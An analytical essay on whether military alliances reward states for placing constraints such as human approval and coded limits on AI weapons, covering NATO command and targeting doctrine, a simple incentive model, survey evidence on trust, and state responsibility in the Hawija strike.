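# Do Military Alliances Reward Constraints on AI Weapons?

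## Coalitions, rules of engagement and constraints on military AI

States that fight alongside allies depend on them for bases, intelligence and forces, and an ally may withhold any of these from a weapon or a targeting system it does not trust. That dependence could give a military a reason to keep its AI under shared rules and human control that partners can verify. It could also lead cautious states to loosen their own rules to stay useful to the alliance's strongest member.

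A coalition is any group of states conducting a military operation together, whether through a standing alliance such as NATO, which has 32 members, or for that operation alone. In *Understanding the Challenge of Legal Interoperability in Coalition Operations*, the Royal Navy barrister Goddard (2017) writes that states gain a larger and more capable force and the legitimacy of acting together. Coalition operations are also more complex, because somebody has to reconcile the differences between the members.

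### Who commands borrowed forces

A coalition commander leads forces lent by individual states. In NATO, the North Atlantic Council approves the operation and its plan by consensus. Each state then transfers authority over particular units to the alliance's top commander, the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, and sets its own conditions on what those units may do, when and where.

The term states use determines how much authority they transfer to a commander. Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025), "operational command" lets the commander use the units anywhere in the assigned area, while "operational control" lets the commander use them only for the plan the Council approved. In both cases, the sending state keeps full command, including discipline. A commander cannot delegate more authority to a subordinate than the state granted.

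Dutch troops in Iraq, for example, took day-to-day orders from a British headquarters, but the Netherlands kept full command of them, kept disciplinary and criminal jurisdiction, and had its own rules on when they could use force. Goddard points out that states can usually also veto a particular activity or leave altogether. States keep this control partly because of domestic politics and partly because they are generally legally responsible for what their own forces do.

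### Rules of engagement, caveats and the red card

Rules of engagement are orders stating when, where and against whom a force may use weapons. Fermann, in *Regulation of the Use of Force in Military Organization and Coalition Forces*, adds that they also set how the force may act and who has the authority to decide. Fermann warns against reading them as a recipe, because soldiers still have to judge the situation in front of them.

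Rules of engagement reflect policy as well as law. According to the US military's *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), they may put certain targets off limits for political or diplomatic reasons. For example, even if the law permits an attack on a railway bridge that carries enemy ammunition, the rules may forbid pilots to bomb bridges without permission from headquarters, because the coalition will want the bridge after the war. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) allows guidance on targets to be stricter than the law of armed conflict but never more permissive.

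A national caveat is a limit that a state places on what its own forces may do within the coalition. Some NATO members, for example, do not allow deadly force to protect property, so a commander who needs a fuel depot guarded will want to know which country's soldiers will guard it. NATO therefore asks contingents to declare their caveats early. Goddard thinks the declarations may still not reveal everything, since states that accept the same rule can apply it differently in the field.

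A red card is a national representative's power to withhold that state's forces or assets from a particular mission, whereas a caveat is a standing limit. Suppose a headquarters assigns a partner's jets to bomb a radio mast, and the partner's representative, with a legal adviser at hand, concludes that the mast is civilian. The representative can then withhold the jets. The mast may still be bombed, because the headquarters can offer the target to another state that interprets the facts differently. In 2021, NATO dropped the phrase "red card holder" from its targeting doctrine but kept the power, which now belongs to a "national approval authority" who can veto that nation's participation.

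### Interoperability, and why law is a separate problem

Interoperability is the ability of different states' forces to operate together. It does not require them to buy the same equipment, and in NATO's *Interoperability* (2023) it includes the use of each other's infrastructure and bases. The alliance divides it into technical, procedural and human dimensions. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *What Is Interoperability* (2025) gives the example of a Norwegian radar, a German air defence unit and a Dutch command post. The radar's data has to reach the Dutch screens in real time (technical), all three have to follow the same steps when the Dutch assign a target to the Germans (procedural), and the crews need a common working language and enough trust to act on what the others tell them (human).

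Allies rehearse all of this. Every year, more than 2,700 operators, engineers and specialists from over 40 nations spend three weeks in Poland testing more than 600 digital and command systems against one another and fixing what fails.

Even if the radar, the procedures and the crews all work perfectly, the German unit's national rules might forbid it to fire at the aircraft that the Norwegians have found. Better communications equipment or shared terminology wouldn't help. Legal interoperability means managing such differences between partners' obligations so that they can still operate together. Some differences come from treaties that one partner has joined and another has not. Goddard thinks differing interpretations of the same obligation arguably matter more. He adds that even partners with identical obligations may be unwilling to rely on each other's decisions about a strike, because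 each state has to satisfy itself, by its own standards, about conduct for which it may be responsible. Exercises can expose such a disagreement but can't resolve it.

### One target, from detection to strike

NATO has a seven-step sequence for targets that appear at short notice, such as a mobile missile launcher under trees: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess. Before any of these steps, the North Atlantic Council approves the broad sets of targets for an operation, and a commander who wants to strike something outside those sets must ask the Council for approval.

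The alliance relies on its members for intelligence and target material, so the drone that films the launcher and the satellite image its crew used to decide where to look may each come from a partner. AI image-recognition software can search hours of video for the outline of a launcher and flag the likely matches.

Analysts fix the target by establishing what the vehicle is and exactly where it stands. A weapon that steers to coordinates needs very precise ones, and when NATO issued its targeting doctrine in 2021, it depended on member states to produce them. Software may help by combining reports from several sensors. Sensors then track the launcher and the ordinary movements of nearby civilians until the strike is over, and a program may transfer the tracking of the launcher from one nation's camera to another's.

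Most of the deciding happens in the step that NATO calls "target". Staff check the rules of engagement, estimate the likely harm to civilians, and choose a weapon. This work depends on partners, because NATO uses the American method for estimating collateral damage, having none of its own, and typically only the states that own a weapon hold its technical data. Software may run the estimate or rank the available weapons. A commander with authority over that kind of target and the representative of the state whose aircraft will carry out the attack then each decide whether to approve it, usually in parallel.

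During the engagement, the aircraft may take off from a base in a second state and refuel from a third state's tanker. The weapon's software may guide it to coordinates that people have chosen, while in an autonomous weapon the software also selects the target. Afterwards, the staff look for any opening the strike has created and assess the damage, often with a partner's imagery and perhaps with a program that compares pictures from before and after. A mistaken damage assessment can send a second aircraft to bomb a launcher that is already destroyed, or leave a working one in place.

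A partner's influence over a strike depends on what it supplied. Goddard describes the red card as belonging to the states whose people and equipment may carry out the mission. A state that supplied a satellite image the week before may have no say in approving the strike, so its leverage comes from deciding whether to share images and on what terms. The state that owns the runway can close it, but only if it knows in time what the flights are for.

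The US Air Force is considering a style of war that would mix allied forces much more. In Air University's *Autonomous Systems, National ROE, and Legal Frameworks in Coalition Mosaic Warfare*, Air Force planners pose two open research questions. The first is how a force that rapidly recombines sensors, deciders and shooters from several nations could account for each nation's rules of engagement. The second is how the alliance could come to trust autonomous systems that are not American.

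### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This wording is close to the definition in a 2023 US Defense Department directive, which Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, call the most commonly cited. No definition is universally accepted, and researchers generally treat autonomy as a matter of degree. A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans for people to approve.

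The same code can serve in both decision support and autonomous weapons. A program that recognises launchers is decision support when it draws a box around a vehicle on an analyst's screen. It becomes part of an autonomous weapon when it is installed in a drone that circles a valley and dives on whatever the program recognises. When an analyst uses the program, a commander and a national representative still consider the particular launcher, its location and the timing. With the drone, their last decision is to approve a search of the valley, and the program picks the vehicle later, when no officer is looking at it. The representative can still use a red card, but has to block the whole search rather than a strike on one target.

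Decision-support AI can still cause harm. Even when it only describes the situation, it influences what commanders think. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that all information does the same. The influence is more worrying when the person approving a strike has little other information. National representatives need the imagery and other intelligence behind a proposed strike to make an informed decision. If they receive only the software's match and a confidence score, they have little basis for disagreeing.

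So human control has to mean that people can actually understand, approve, limit and stop a system's use of force, not just that a person is somewhere in the sequence. Allies word this standard differently, and NATO has its own principles. In the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the experts have moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Hepworth and colleagues would replace control with command. They argue that "control" presupposes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them, and they prefer a model closer to how officers give subordinates an aim and some limits, then leave the execution to them. That may suit a single military well, but it would require much more trust from a coalition partner, which would rely on limits somebody else had set beforehand and have no decision on each target to accept or refuse.

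### The constraints at issue

A constraint is a limit on what a military AI system may do. The ones that matter for allies have forerunners in the orders that NATO commanders already give to people:

- Human approval of each attack. NATO gives "target engagement authority" to particular commanders, who may delegate it only where they have permission to.
- Limits of area, time and target type. When NATO restricts a target, the entry has to state precisely what the restriction is, how long it lasts and who may lift it. For the drone, the equivalent might be one valley, for two hours, launchers only.
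- The power to stop a system. Forces should cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Nobody can do that with a weapon that is beyond recall.
- Record-keeping. NATO requires formal records of targeting decisions and of the advice behind them, especially when staff develop a target and when the commander decides on it.
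- Forbidden uses. NATO keeps a no-strike list of places and things that law or policy protects, a working hospital for instance. A state might likewise forbid the use of an AI system against people and allow it only against vehicles.

It matters a lot whether such a limit is set by an order or by software. For the two hours over the valley, an order would require the crew not to launch early and to call the drone back at the end. In software, the limit would be a boundary and a timer, and the drone would not attack outside them whatever the crew wanted. An order works with any machine, and a commander can change it quickly when the situation changes, but it relies on people knowing it, remembering it under fire and obeying it. A coded limit doesn't depend on anyone remembering it, but the drone will follow it even when it is wrong, and the drone's owner could remove it in an update that no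 partner sees.

Some constraints can't be written entirely into software. NATO leaves the commander to judge whether expected civilian losses are excessive relative to the military advantage, and its method for estimating collateral damage informs that judgement but does not replace it. Stopping a system requires a working radio link, which is an engineering matter, but also an order naming who may stop it. Automatic logs can record what the software recommended, but that record does not show why an officer accepted the recommendation.

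Coalitions make coded constraints harder to implement. Goddard describes how members of a coalition force may have to comply with national and coalition rules at the same time. A soldier can more or less remember both sets of rules, but somebody has to load both sets of limits into a drone, and load them again when the drone passes to another nation's command or a government adds a caveat during the operation. If the drone holds only its owner's limits, whoever launches it has to enforce the partner's caveat manually.

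## The argument that allies reward constrained systems

Loading two nations' limits into one drone takes work, and the limits may cost the drone some targets. A military might accept both if its allies gave it more help in return. For that to happen, five things have to be true:

1. The state needs things that its partners hold, such as bases, intelligence or forces.
2. Partners withhold these things from systems they distrust.
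3. Partners can tell constrained systems from unconstrained ones.
4. Losing the partners' help would hurt the state more than the constraint does.
5. When partners want different limits, they settle on the stricter rule.

### What fails if a premise is false

A state that can do without its allies loses nothing when they refuse to help, but few states can. The Atlantic Council's *By alienating its intelligence partners, the US risks losing more than trust* argues that even the United States cannot form a complete intelligence picture of the world alone. But how much a state needs its allies varies a lot between operations. An air force that can fly from an aircraft carrier has much less need for an ally's runway, so its government can ignore a refusal that it would otherwise have to negotiate over.

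Even where a country needs an ally's help, the argument holds only if the ally refuses because it distrusts the system. An ally may instead close its runway because it thinks the war is illegal or because an election is near. It will then close the runway to crewed bombers too, and adding a human approval step to the drone wouldn't reopen it. Intelligence agencies also withhold information for reasons unrelated to the system. Byman (2025) cites two former senior intelligence officials, one British and one American, who say that sharing is uneven and the exception rather than the norm, despite good intentions. If an ally already shares little with anyone, it can't withhold much more in response to a system it dislikes.

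If allies can't tell constrained systems from unconstrained ones, a state can announce a constraint, leave it out, and receive the same help. Checking for a constraint is hard even for the system's owner. A War on the Rocks article argues that the US defence department can't independently verify what its AI vendors deliver. An ally without access to the vendor or the code would presumably find it harder still, unless the owner allowed inspections or joint tests.

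Constraints also make a weapon less effective. A launcher hidden under trees may drive away while a human decides whether to approve the attack, and a drone confined to one valley can't attack targets in the next. If those losses outweigh the value of an ally's help, a rational military will keep the looser system and accept the ally's refusal.

The last premise is about disagreement among the partners. Under a strictest common rule, everyone follows the most restrictive position any partner holds, so one cautious ally can change how the whole coalition uses AI. Under separate national rules, each partner follows its own position, and the drone's owner may only have to constrain the flights that leave from the cautious ally's runway. NATO can't simply impose a common answer. It has no way to enforce AI standards, and its members' ethical assessments differ, according to *Calibrating NATO's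 Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

### An illustrative model

A small model with invented numbers illustrates how these conditions trade off against each other. Help and cost are measured in the same arbitrary units.

Partner *i* holds an asset worth *a* to the state. The partner lends it with probability *p* if the system looks constrained and *q* if it does not. The values of *a*, *p* and *q* can differ between partners. Partners judge the system correctly with probability *s*. The state loses *k* by constraining the system, which covers missed targets, slower decisions and engineering.

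Suppose the state builds the constraint in. With probability *s* the partner recognises this and lends with probability *p*. With probability 1 − *s* it mistakes the system for an unconstrained one and lends with probability *q*. On average, the state gets

a[sp + (1 − s)q].

Now suppose the state leaves the constraint out. The partner notices with probability *s* and lends with probability *q*, but with probability 1 − *s* it is fooled and lends with probability *p*. On average, the state gets

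a[sq + (1 − s)p].

The difference between the two is what the constraint earns from that partner: a(2s − 1)(p − q). Adding this up over all the partners and comparing it with the cost, the constraint pays if

(2s − 1) × Σa(p − q) > k.

The factor 2s − 1 equals 1 when partners never make mistakes. It equals 0 when *s* is 0.5, meaning that partners do no better than chance, and the constraint then brings no reward, however valuable the assets are.

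In an example with two partners, one owns a base worth 30, which it lends with probability 0.9 to a system that looks constrained and 0.4 to one that doesn't. The other has intelligence worth 20, which it shares with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. If the partners always judge correctly whether a system is constrained, the constraint adds 30 × 0.5 = 15 from the base and 20 × 0.2 = 4 from the intelligence, for a total gain of 19. This outweighs the constraint's disadvantages if they amount to 10. If partners are right only 70% of the time, the gain falls to 0.4 × 19 = 7.6 and no longer does. The constraint breaks even where 2*s* − 1 = 10/19, so *s*, the probability that partners judge correctly, must be about 0.76.

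A single *s* also doesn't distinguish allies that believe too much from allies that believe too little. If partners recognise constrained systems with probability s₁ and unconstrained ones with probability s₀, the factor becomes s₁ + s₀ − 1. An ally that believes every assurance has s₁ = 1 and s₀ = 0, so the factor is 0 and a state that constrained its drone gets no reward for doing so. The factor is also 0 for an ally that believes no assurances.

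Even perfect judgement can't save the constraint if the rest of the example changes:

| Change to the example, with s = 1 | Base | Intelligence | Third partner | Total, against a cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 × 0.5 = 15 | 4 | none | 19: pays |
| A substitute cuts the base's worth to 10 | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 4 | none | 9: fails |
| A threat raises the base's q to 0.8 | 30 × 0.1 = 3 | 4 | none | 7: fails |
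| A third partner, with forces worth 25, prefers the unconstrained system (p = 0.5, q = 0.9) | 15 | 4 | 25 × (−0.4) = −10 | 9: fails |

The substitute might be a carrier or a runway in a less demanding country. The enemy's missiles might also be able to reach the host, which would then open its base to almost any system that helps defend it. This is a problem for the argument, because allies would then be least selective in the most serious wars. The third partner might consider human approval too slow against incoming missiles. The argument therefore needs partners to settle on the stricter rule, because otherwise one ally's objection to a constraint can cancel another's reward for it.

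The model's estimate of the reward can also be too low. It adds the values of the base and the intelligence, but a strike may need both. Suppose they are worth 50 together and nothing separately, and the two partners decide independently. The state then gets both with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 when its system looks constrained and 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 when it doesn't. With perfect judgement, the constraint is worth 50 × 0.53 = 26.5 rather than 19. A military that depends on many partners therefore stands to lose more from distrust than one that can operate with whatever support it gets.

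The cost *k* is a net figure too. If human approval also prevents mistakes that the military would regret, such as bombing its own troops, *k* is smaller than the loss from missed targets. Human approval could even be worth having without allies, in which case the alliance isn't the reason for the constraint.

### A constrained mode for joint operations

So far, the state has had to choose one kind of system for all its operations. If the constraint is in software, the state could turn it on when fighting alongside partners and off when fighting alone. Suppose that 40% of its operations are joint and that the cost of the constraint is spread evenly over all operations. The cost then falls from 10 to 4, while the partners' assets are worth as much as before. The constraint is now worth having even if partners judge correctly only 70% of the time, since the benefit of 7.6 exceeds the cost of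 4. If partners judge perfectly, the constraint is also worth having under every change in the table.

Partners now have to judge whether a switch is on, which is probably harder than judging whether a system has a limit at all. If *s* drops to 0.6, the benefit of the constraint is 0.2 × 19 = 3.8, slightly too little to justify it. Still, the permanent constraint costs 6 more, and each 0.1 of accuracy is worth 3.8, so it would be the better choice only if the switch reduced the partners' accuracy by more than about 0.16. This leaves out the expense of training crews and testing software in two modes, which could reduce the switch's advantage.

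So allied pressure may well produce constraints that last only as long as the joint operation. Such constraints might satisfy a partner that worries about its own part in a strike, but they would do little for a partner whose voters object to the weapon wherever its owner uses it. They also would not help people in the places where the owner fights alone.

### Shared ethics and interoperability

The best-known arguments in this area start from interoperability rather than incentives. Stanley-Lockman (2021), in *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that ethical differences between allies could damage their operations as well as their politics. Allies with different views may field their systems under different legal authorisations and rules of engagement. If each thinks the other's systems rest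 on unacceptable assumptions, their forces may be unable to communicate and operate together. States with higher ethical thresholds may also contribute less, and their partners may then feel that these states aren't taking an equal share of the risk to life.

Stanley-Lockman focuses on software for command, intelligence, cyber detection and mission support, and does not address autonomous weapons. The argument therefore applies most directly to decision-support systems, where a partner's objection is likely to be about what the software recommends and who is accountable for the result.

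An article from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) traces the problem to engineering. Developers decide which data to use, how to label it and what counts as an acceptable outcome, and their choices depend on their government's views on human control and accountability. Two countries whose governments disagree on ethics can therefore end up with technically different systems, and these differences are hard to fix after purchase. In a joint operation, one state may bring a system that another cannot use or accept, which in the worst case makes the operation impossible. The article recommended that NATO set common principles early.

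Two allies might each train software to find missile launchers. One government tells its developers that the program should flag a vehicle only when it is very likely to be a launcher, because a mistaken strike is worse than a missed launcher. The other government prefers more alerts and expects analysts to weed out the false ones. An officer from the first country who receives the second country's alerts may treat them as near certainties, which is dangerous even though both programs work as intended.

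These are good reasons for allies to have the same rules, but weaker reasons for those rules to be strict. If every ally accepted drones with hardly any limits, none would bring a system that the others refused to work with. Stanley-Lockman's point about unequal risk even suggests that allies may complain about the cautious member. One reason the stricter rule might still prevail is that a government bound by a treaty or by its parliament often can't loosen its rules, whereas a government with looser rules can usually tighten them for one operation. But if the stricter state would contribute little, the others may prefer to leave it out.

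The US position has changed since these arguments appeared. In 2021, according to Stanley-Lockman, the United States was the only country to have adopted ethical principles for military AI, and some allies were modelling their own approaches on them. By January 2026, those principles were absent from the Pentagon's new AI strategy (Defense One, 2026). The strategy did not explicitly drop the older preference for meaningful human control, which left commanders room to interpret it differently or ignore it. BISI's *Pentagon AI Integration and Anthropic* predicts that the Pentagon's demand for AI companies to permit "all lawful purposes" will conflict with stricter European and Commonwealth rules where allies build their defence systems around American models. CSET's case for alignment still stands, but the United States, which CSET expected to lead it, now puts less emphasis on written limits.

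Common principles may do little to settle disagreements among allies. NATO adopted principles for responsible AI, partly to enable interoperability. The National Interest's *Shared Responsibility* argues that broad principles and technical standards leave out the hardest part, what commanders decide to do with the systems. Coalition members frequently discover once fighting starts that they disagree about strategy and policy. Two governments that endorse human responsibility can still disagree about whether an officer with twenty seconds to approve a match is exercising it.

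Shared testing might build more trust than shared wording. In *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox*, also from 2021, Stanley-Lockman notes that the United States already has agreements under which countries use each other's test facilities for a fee. If a system behaves predictably at an ally's range, in conditions its developers did not choose, the ally has some evidence of its own. In the model, this raises *s*. It may also raise *p*, because the ally has fewer reasons to doubt the system. However, a good test result for an unconstrained system could also raise *q* and reduce the reward for constraint.

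### How AI strains alliances

Lin-Greenberg (2020) argues in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* that AI could make it harder for coalitions to divide work, share information and reach decisions, all of which they already struggle to do. Most of these difficulties would remain even if the allies agreed completely about ethics.

Some allies will have capable military AI and others won't. Lin-Greenberg compares this with the air war over Kosovo in 1999, when many NATO members had few precision-guided weapons and little training with them, so a handful of allies did most of the bombing. The states with AI may come to resent the states without it. In September 2026, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, told a Washington summit that NATO partners and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence group could not match American scale. The Next Web's *Pentagon AI chief says US allies lack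 the resources to keep pace* (2026) reports that Stanley's office is coaching these allies.

Weak allies can still have leverage, depending on what they supply. An American drone fleet may make an ally's older jets less useful, but the ally's runway and a radar station close to the enemy's border remain as useful as ever. Lin-Greenberg notes that some allies are better placed than others to collect data on a shared rival, and AI systems need a lot of data. Well-located allies may therefore have the most influence over American AI, whatever the state of their own technology.

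Getting allies to share the data is difficult. To recognise a missile site, software has to learn from many images of known sites. Intelligence services usually protect themselves by sharing finished reports, which leave out technical detail. But training needs large quantities of raw files, which can reveal exactly how good a country's sensors are. Even when allies are willing to share, they store their data in different formats on separate classified networks. If one ally protects its files badly, an enemy could corrupt them and mislead software that the whole coalition uses.

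Constraining the AI system helps with only some of this. An ally that fears exposing its satellites will withhold its raw images no matter how carefully the partner controls its drones. In the model, that ally's *p* and *q* are both low and close together. Lin-Greenberg suggests secure multiparty computation, in which software calculates a result from several parties' data without revealing any party's data to the others. An alliance centre could then identify possible targets while keeping each member's images secret.

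Other allies fear that the intelligence they share will be misused. Lin-Greenberg mentions that Turkey may have used intelligence shared for the campaign against Islamic State to target Kurdish forces in northern Syria. Hiding the raw images would not have prevented that, since the danger was in how the recipient used the information. A constraint could matter a great deal here, because an ally might share its images if it were confident that the system would search only for certain targets in a certain area.

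The third difficulty is time. Lin-Greenberg describes a US exercise in which a sensor in space detected a simulated enemy ship, the network automatically sent another sensor to identify it, and AI then chose a nearby destroyer as the best platform to attack it. This was much faster than without AI. But allied governments need time to consult each other, and a national representative needs time to decide whether to use a red card. A pause for approval becomes a greater disadvantage as the rest of the sequence gets faster.

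NATO has had to adapt to shorter decision times before. In the late 1970s, its analysts cut their estimate of how long the Warsaw Pact would need to prepare an attack from 30 days to 14, which reduced the time for allied deliberation from a week to four days. NATO gave senior commanders more authority to order defensive measures without waiting for political approval. Lin-Greenberg proposes something similar for AI, but warns that junior commanders may then use force in ways their governments don't want.

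Speed therefore changes which constraints are practical. Human approval of each attack becomes difficult when an attack has to happen within seconds. Limiting a weapon to one valley, two hours and one type of vehicle doesn't delay the attack, because the allies can settle those limits the day before. A fast-moving coalition that wants to keep its members' trust might move towards such limits, even though they give partners no say over each target.

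Lin-Greenberg also expects states that master military AI early to gain influence over an alliance's norms and doctrine, as Estonia did in NATO with its expertise in cyber warfare. Those states might use that influence to promote strict rules, but if the leader in AI prefers loose ones, its technical advantage makes partners less likely to settle on the stricter rule.

### Whether allies trust a partner's AI

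The argument depends on the gap between *p* and *q*, so it would help to know how much less allies trust a partner's system when it lacks constraints. Surveys offer some indirect evidence. Lin-Greenberg cites one in which 74% of South Koreans and 72% of Germans opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52% of Americans. South Korea and Germany together host over 60,000 US troops, and Lin-Greenberg suggests that their governments might oppose an ally's use of AI-enabled lethal weapons from their territory. The argument needs public distrust to lead governments to restrict the use of their territory in this way, but Lin-Greenberg's suggestion is a prediction.

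More recent results look more permissive. In January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries for *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026). They asked how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The fully autonomous system had the least support in every country, but its average score fell below the middle of the seven-point scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. The German average was above the midpoint. The question described a defensive system, which may explain part of the contrast with the older survey, so these results are not enough to conclude that Germans have changed their minds.

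The pattern partly fits the argument, because support fell most sharply where AI used lethal force without human involvement. A government would find it harder to persuade its voters to accept an ally's autonomous weapons at its bases than an ally's image-analysis software. But people who disliked fully autonomous weapons were not generally hostile to military AI, so public pressure on a host government would probably focus on autonomous weapons rather than on most decision-support systems.

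Jungherr and colleagues found that British respondents who trusted the United States more were also more supportive of military AI, by 0.04 of a point for each extra point of trust. They found no clear link in the other European countries. The British effect is tiny, but it raises the possibility that trust in the United States matters separately from trust in the technology. An ally that trusts the United States might let it use a base for AI systems with or without constraints, which would raise *q* and shrink the reward, while an ally that has lost that trust might refuse both kinds of system.

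Evidence conflicts on whether threats change public support for AI weapons. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup poll in which 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it, but opinions changed if respondents believed another country was working on them. That resembles the case in the table where danger makes a host less selective. The Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China in which support did not differ significantly whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Information about targeting risks, such as attacking the wrong target, affected people similarly in all four countries. If Germans and Americans react alike to that danger, a constraint that reduces such errors might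 reassure both, and the allies would have less to disagree about.

Voters don't decide whether to release a satellite image, so officers' views may matter more. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) ran an experiment in October 2023 with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer read nine randomly assembled descriptions of an AI system that the US Army was using in a large war, then rated how much they trusted it. The descriptions varied in nine ways, including the system's precision, its autonomy, the number of civilians killed and the regulation governing it. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

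The officers gave fully autonomous systems an average trust score of 0.59 and systems that shared control with people 0.68. They trusted manually operated systems less than those with shared control, so more human control didn't always mean more trust. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation, but US regulation raised it almost as much. These differences are far smaller than the 0.5 gap that the worked example assumed in the probability of lending a base, though trust scores aren't probabilities. If allied officers' decisions were no more sensitive to constraints than their trust scores were, the constraint's benefits would rarely outweigh its drawbacks.

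Civilian deaths mattered much more, with the highest death tolls reducing trust by 0.31. An allied officer who thinks the same way may care more about how many civilians the last ten strikes killed than about whether a person approved each strike. In that case, a military could gain more from an accurate system with a good record than from a visible approval procedure, unless the good record depends on that procedure.

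These results come from nearly 100 officers, a sample that *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko's shorter account for the Modern War Institute, describes as unrepresentative of the US military. In a follow-up, nearly 500 officer cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept inaccurate systems, particularly ones that contributed a lot to the mission.

The experiment mentioned other countries only by naming, in each description, one that had adopted the technology: China, Russia, Turkey, France, Israel or Saudi Arabia. Whether that country was an adversary, an ally or a partner made no difference to the officers' trust. But the officers were always rating their own army's system, and Jungherr and colleagues did not ask about a partner's AI either. A more direct test would describe an American drone to German or South Korean officers and ask whether they would recommend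 opening the base. It would vary whether a person approves each attack and whether inspectors from the officers' own country have checked this.

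## When a state answers for its partner's strikes

International law can make a state liable for helping with a partner's unlawful strike. This gives an ally a reason to refuse bases or satellite images for a system it distrusts, even if its voters have no objection. The strength of that reason depends on what the ally contributes. A state whose own pilots drop the bombs has much more to fear from a partner's faulty software than one that lends a runway.

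The main rules are in the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. They are influential but not binding in the way a treaty is. A state is responsible under them for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches its own obligations.

### Responsibility for a state's own forces

A state is responsible for what its soldiers do in an official capacity, even if they disobey its rules of engagement. Putting them under a foreign commander rarely changes this. As Goddard explains, responsibility passes to the other state only if the troops are under its exclusive direction and control, and governments almost never give that up.

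*Jaloud v. Netherlands* (2014), a case about an Iraqi man shot dead at a checkpoint, tested this rule. Dutch troops in Iraq took daily orders from a British headquarters, but the European Court of Human Rights held that their conduct was attributable to the Netherlands because the Dutch government had kept authority over them. The judgment has only indirect relevance outside the European Convention on Human Rights, but Goddard thinks it shows how other courts might apply the rule.

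Lending troops to an international organisation doesn't reliably free a state from responsibility either. In 2007, the European Court attributed detentions by the NATO-led force in Kosovo to the United Nations alone. Its reasoning drew wide criticism, and in 2011 the court declined to treat the coalition in Iraq the same way. The Dutch Supreme Court was stricter in 2013, in cases about Dutch peacekeepers in a UN force who had evicted people from their compound when Srebrenica fell in 1995. It attributed the evictions to the Netherlands, partly because the Dutch government could have prevented them if it had known in time. On that view, a state with a red card may have to answer for what its forces do, because it could have withheld them.

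If a Dutch jet bombs a vehicle that an American program has picked out, the Netherlands is responsible for the attack. If the pilot was also following American orders, the attack may be attributable to both countries, but the Netherlands remains responsible.

### The bombing of Hawija

On 2 June 2015, Dutch warplanes in the US-led coalition against Islamic State struck a bomb factory in Hawija, in northern Iraq. The attack killed at least 70 civilians, according to Just Security. In January 2025, a commission of inquiry led by former justice minister Winnie Sorgdrager published its findings.

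*Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (Dutch News, 2025) reports that the Dutch approved the strike after American investigators advised them that civilian casualties were unlikely at night. The commission found that the Dutch could and should have known that people lived around the factory, many of them displaced by the war. They also had too little information about how much explosive was inside. According to PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, the commission thought the Netherlands had too little access to the partners' intelligence on which it based its decision.

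Jeanine Hennis, the defence minister at the time of the strike, also told the Dutch parliament that the pilot could have aborted the mission if worried about the risks. But according to the commission, the weapons worked remotely and the pilot had no say.

The commission (Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija) later reopened its inquiry to consider recovered video. In an addendum sent to the Dutch Ministry of Defence in January 2026, it described clear daylight footage of the damage. The whole industrial zone was destroyed, not just the complex containing the target, and part of the nearest residential district was in ruins. The commission kept its main conclusion that the Netherlands had lacked intelligence and knowingly taken risks.

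That is harsher than the government's own explanation. When the defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, apologised in Kirkuk the same month, he blamed inaccurate intelligence, according to Shafaq News' *Netherlands admits "error" in deadly 2015 Hawija airstrike* (2026). But a government that knows its partner has shared little information can ask for more or decline the mission. The Netherlands denied legal liability, although a vote in parliament led it to fund a €4 million compensation scheme for the region.

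Hawija gives allies a strong reason to question a partner's targeting before their own pilots act on it. Just Security names intelligence sharing between allies as one of the main lessons, and the Dutch cabinet accepted all the commission's recommendations in March 2025. An ally that has learned this lesson might well refuse a target backed only by a software match and a confidence score. But it would have the same reason to refuse if the match came from a human analyst who wouldn't show the evidence. The partner earns the ally's help by sharing more information, which it could do with or without limits on its AI.

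### Helping with a partner's strike

An ally that supplies a runway, fuel or images doesn't carry out the attack, so it is responsible only for its assistance. Under Article 16 of the International Law Commission's articles, assisting an unlawful act is itself wrongful if the help contributes significantly to the act, the assisting state knows the circumstances, and the act would also be unlawful for the assisting state. The help doesn't have to be essential, so a host can't excuse itself on the grounds that the bombers could have flown from somewhere else.

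Lawyers disagree about what an assisting state must know or intend to be held responsible. Article 16 requires knowledge of the circumstances, but the Commission's commentary also requires that the state intend to facilitate the unlawful conduct. In 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice said that a helper must at least be aware of the perpetrator's specific intent. Goddard reports that critics find the Commission's intention test too restrictive, and that some would accept a lower standard in certain circumstances.

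A host might read credible reports that its guest's drones attack vehicles without checking who is inside. If liability requires intent, the host is not liable unless it means to help with unlawful attacks. If knowledge is enough, it is liable once it knows the facts that make the next attacks unlawful. Under a lower standard, it might be liable for ignoring the reports. Goddard also draws an awkward consequence from the knowledge requirement: a host that chooses not to ask what its guest is doing arguably bears no responsibility.

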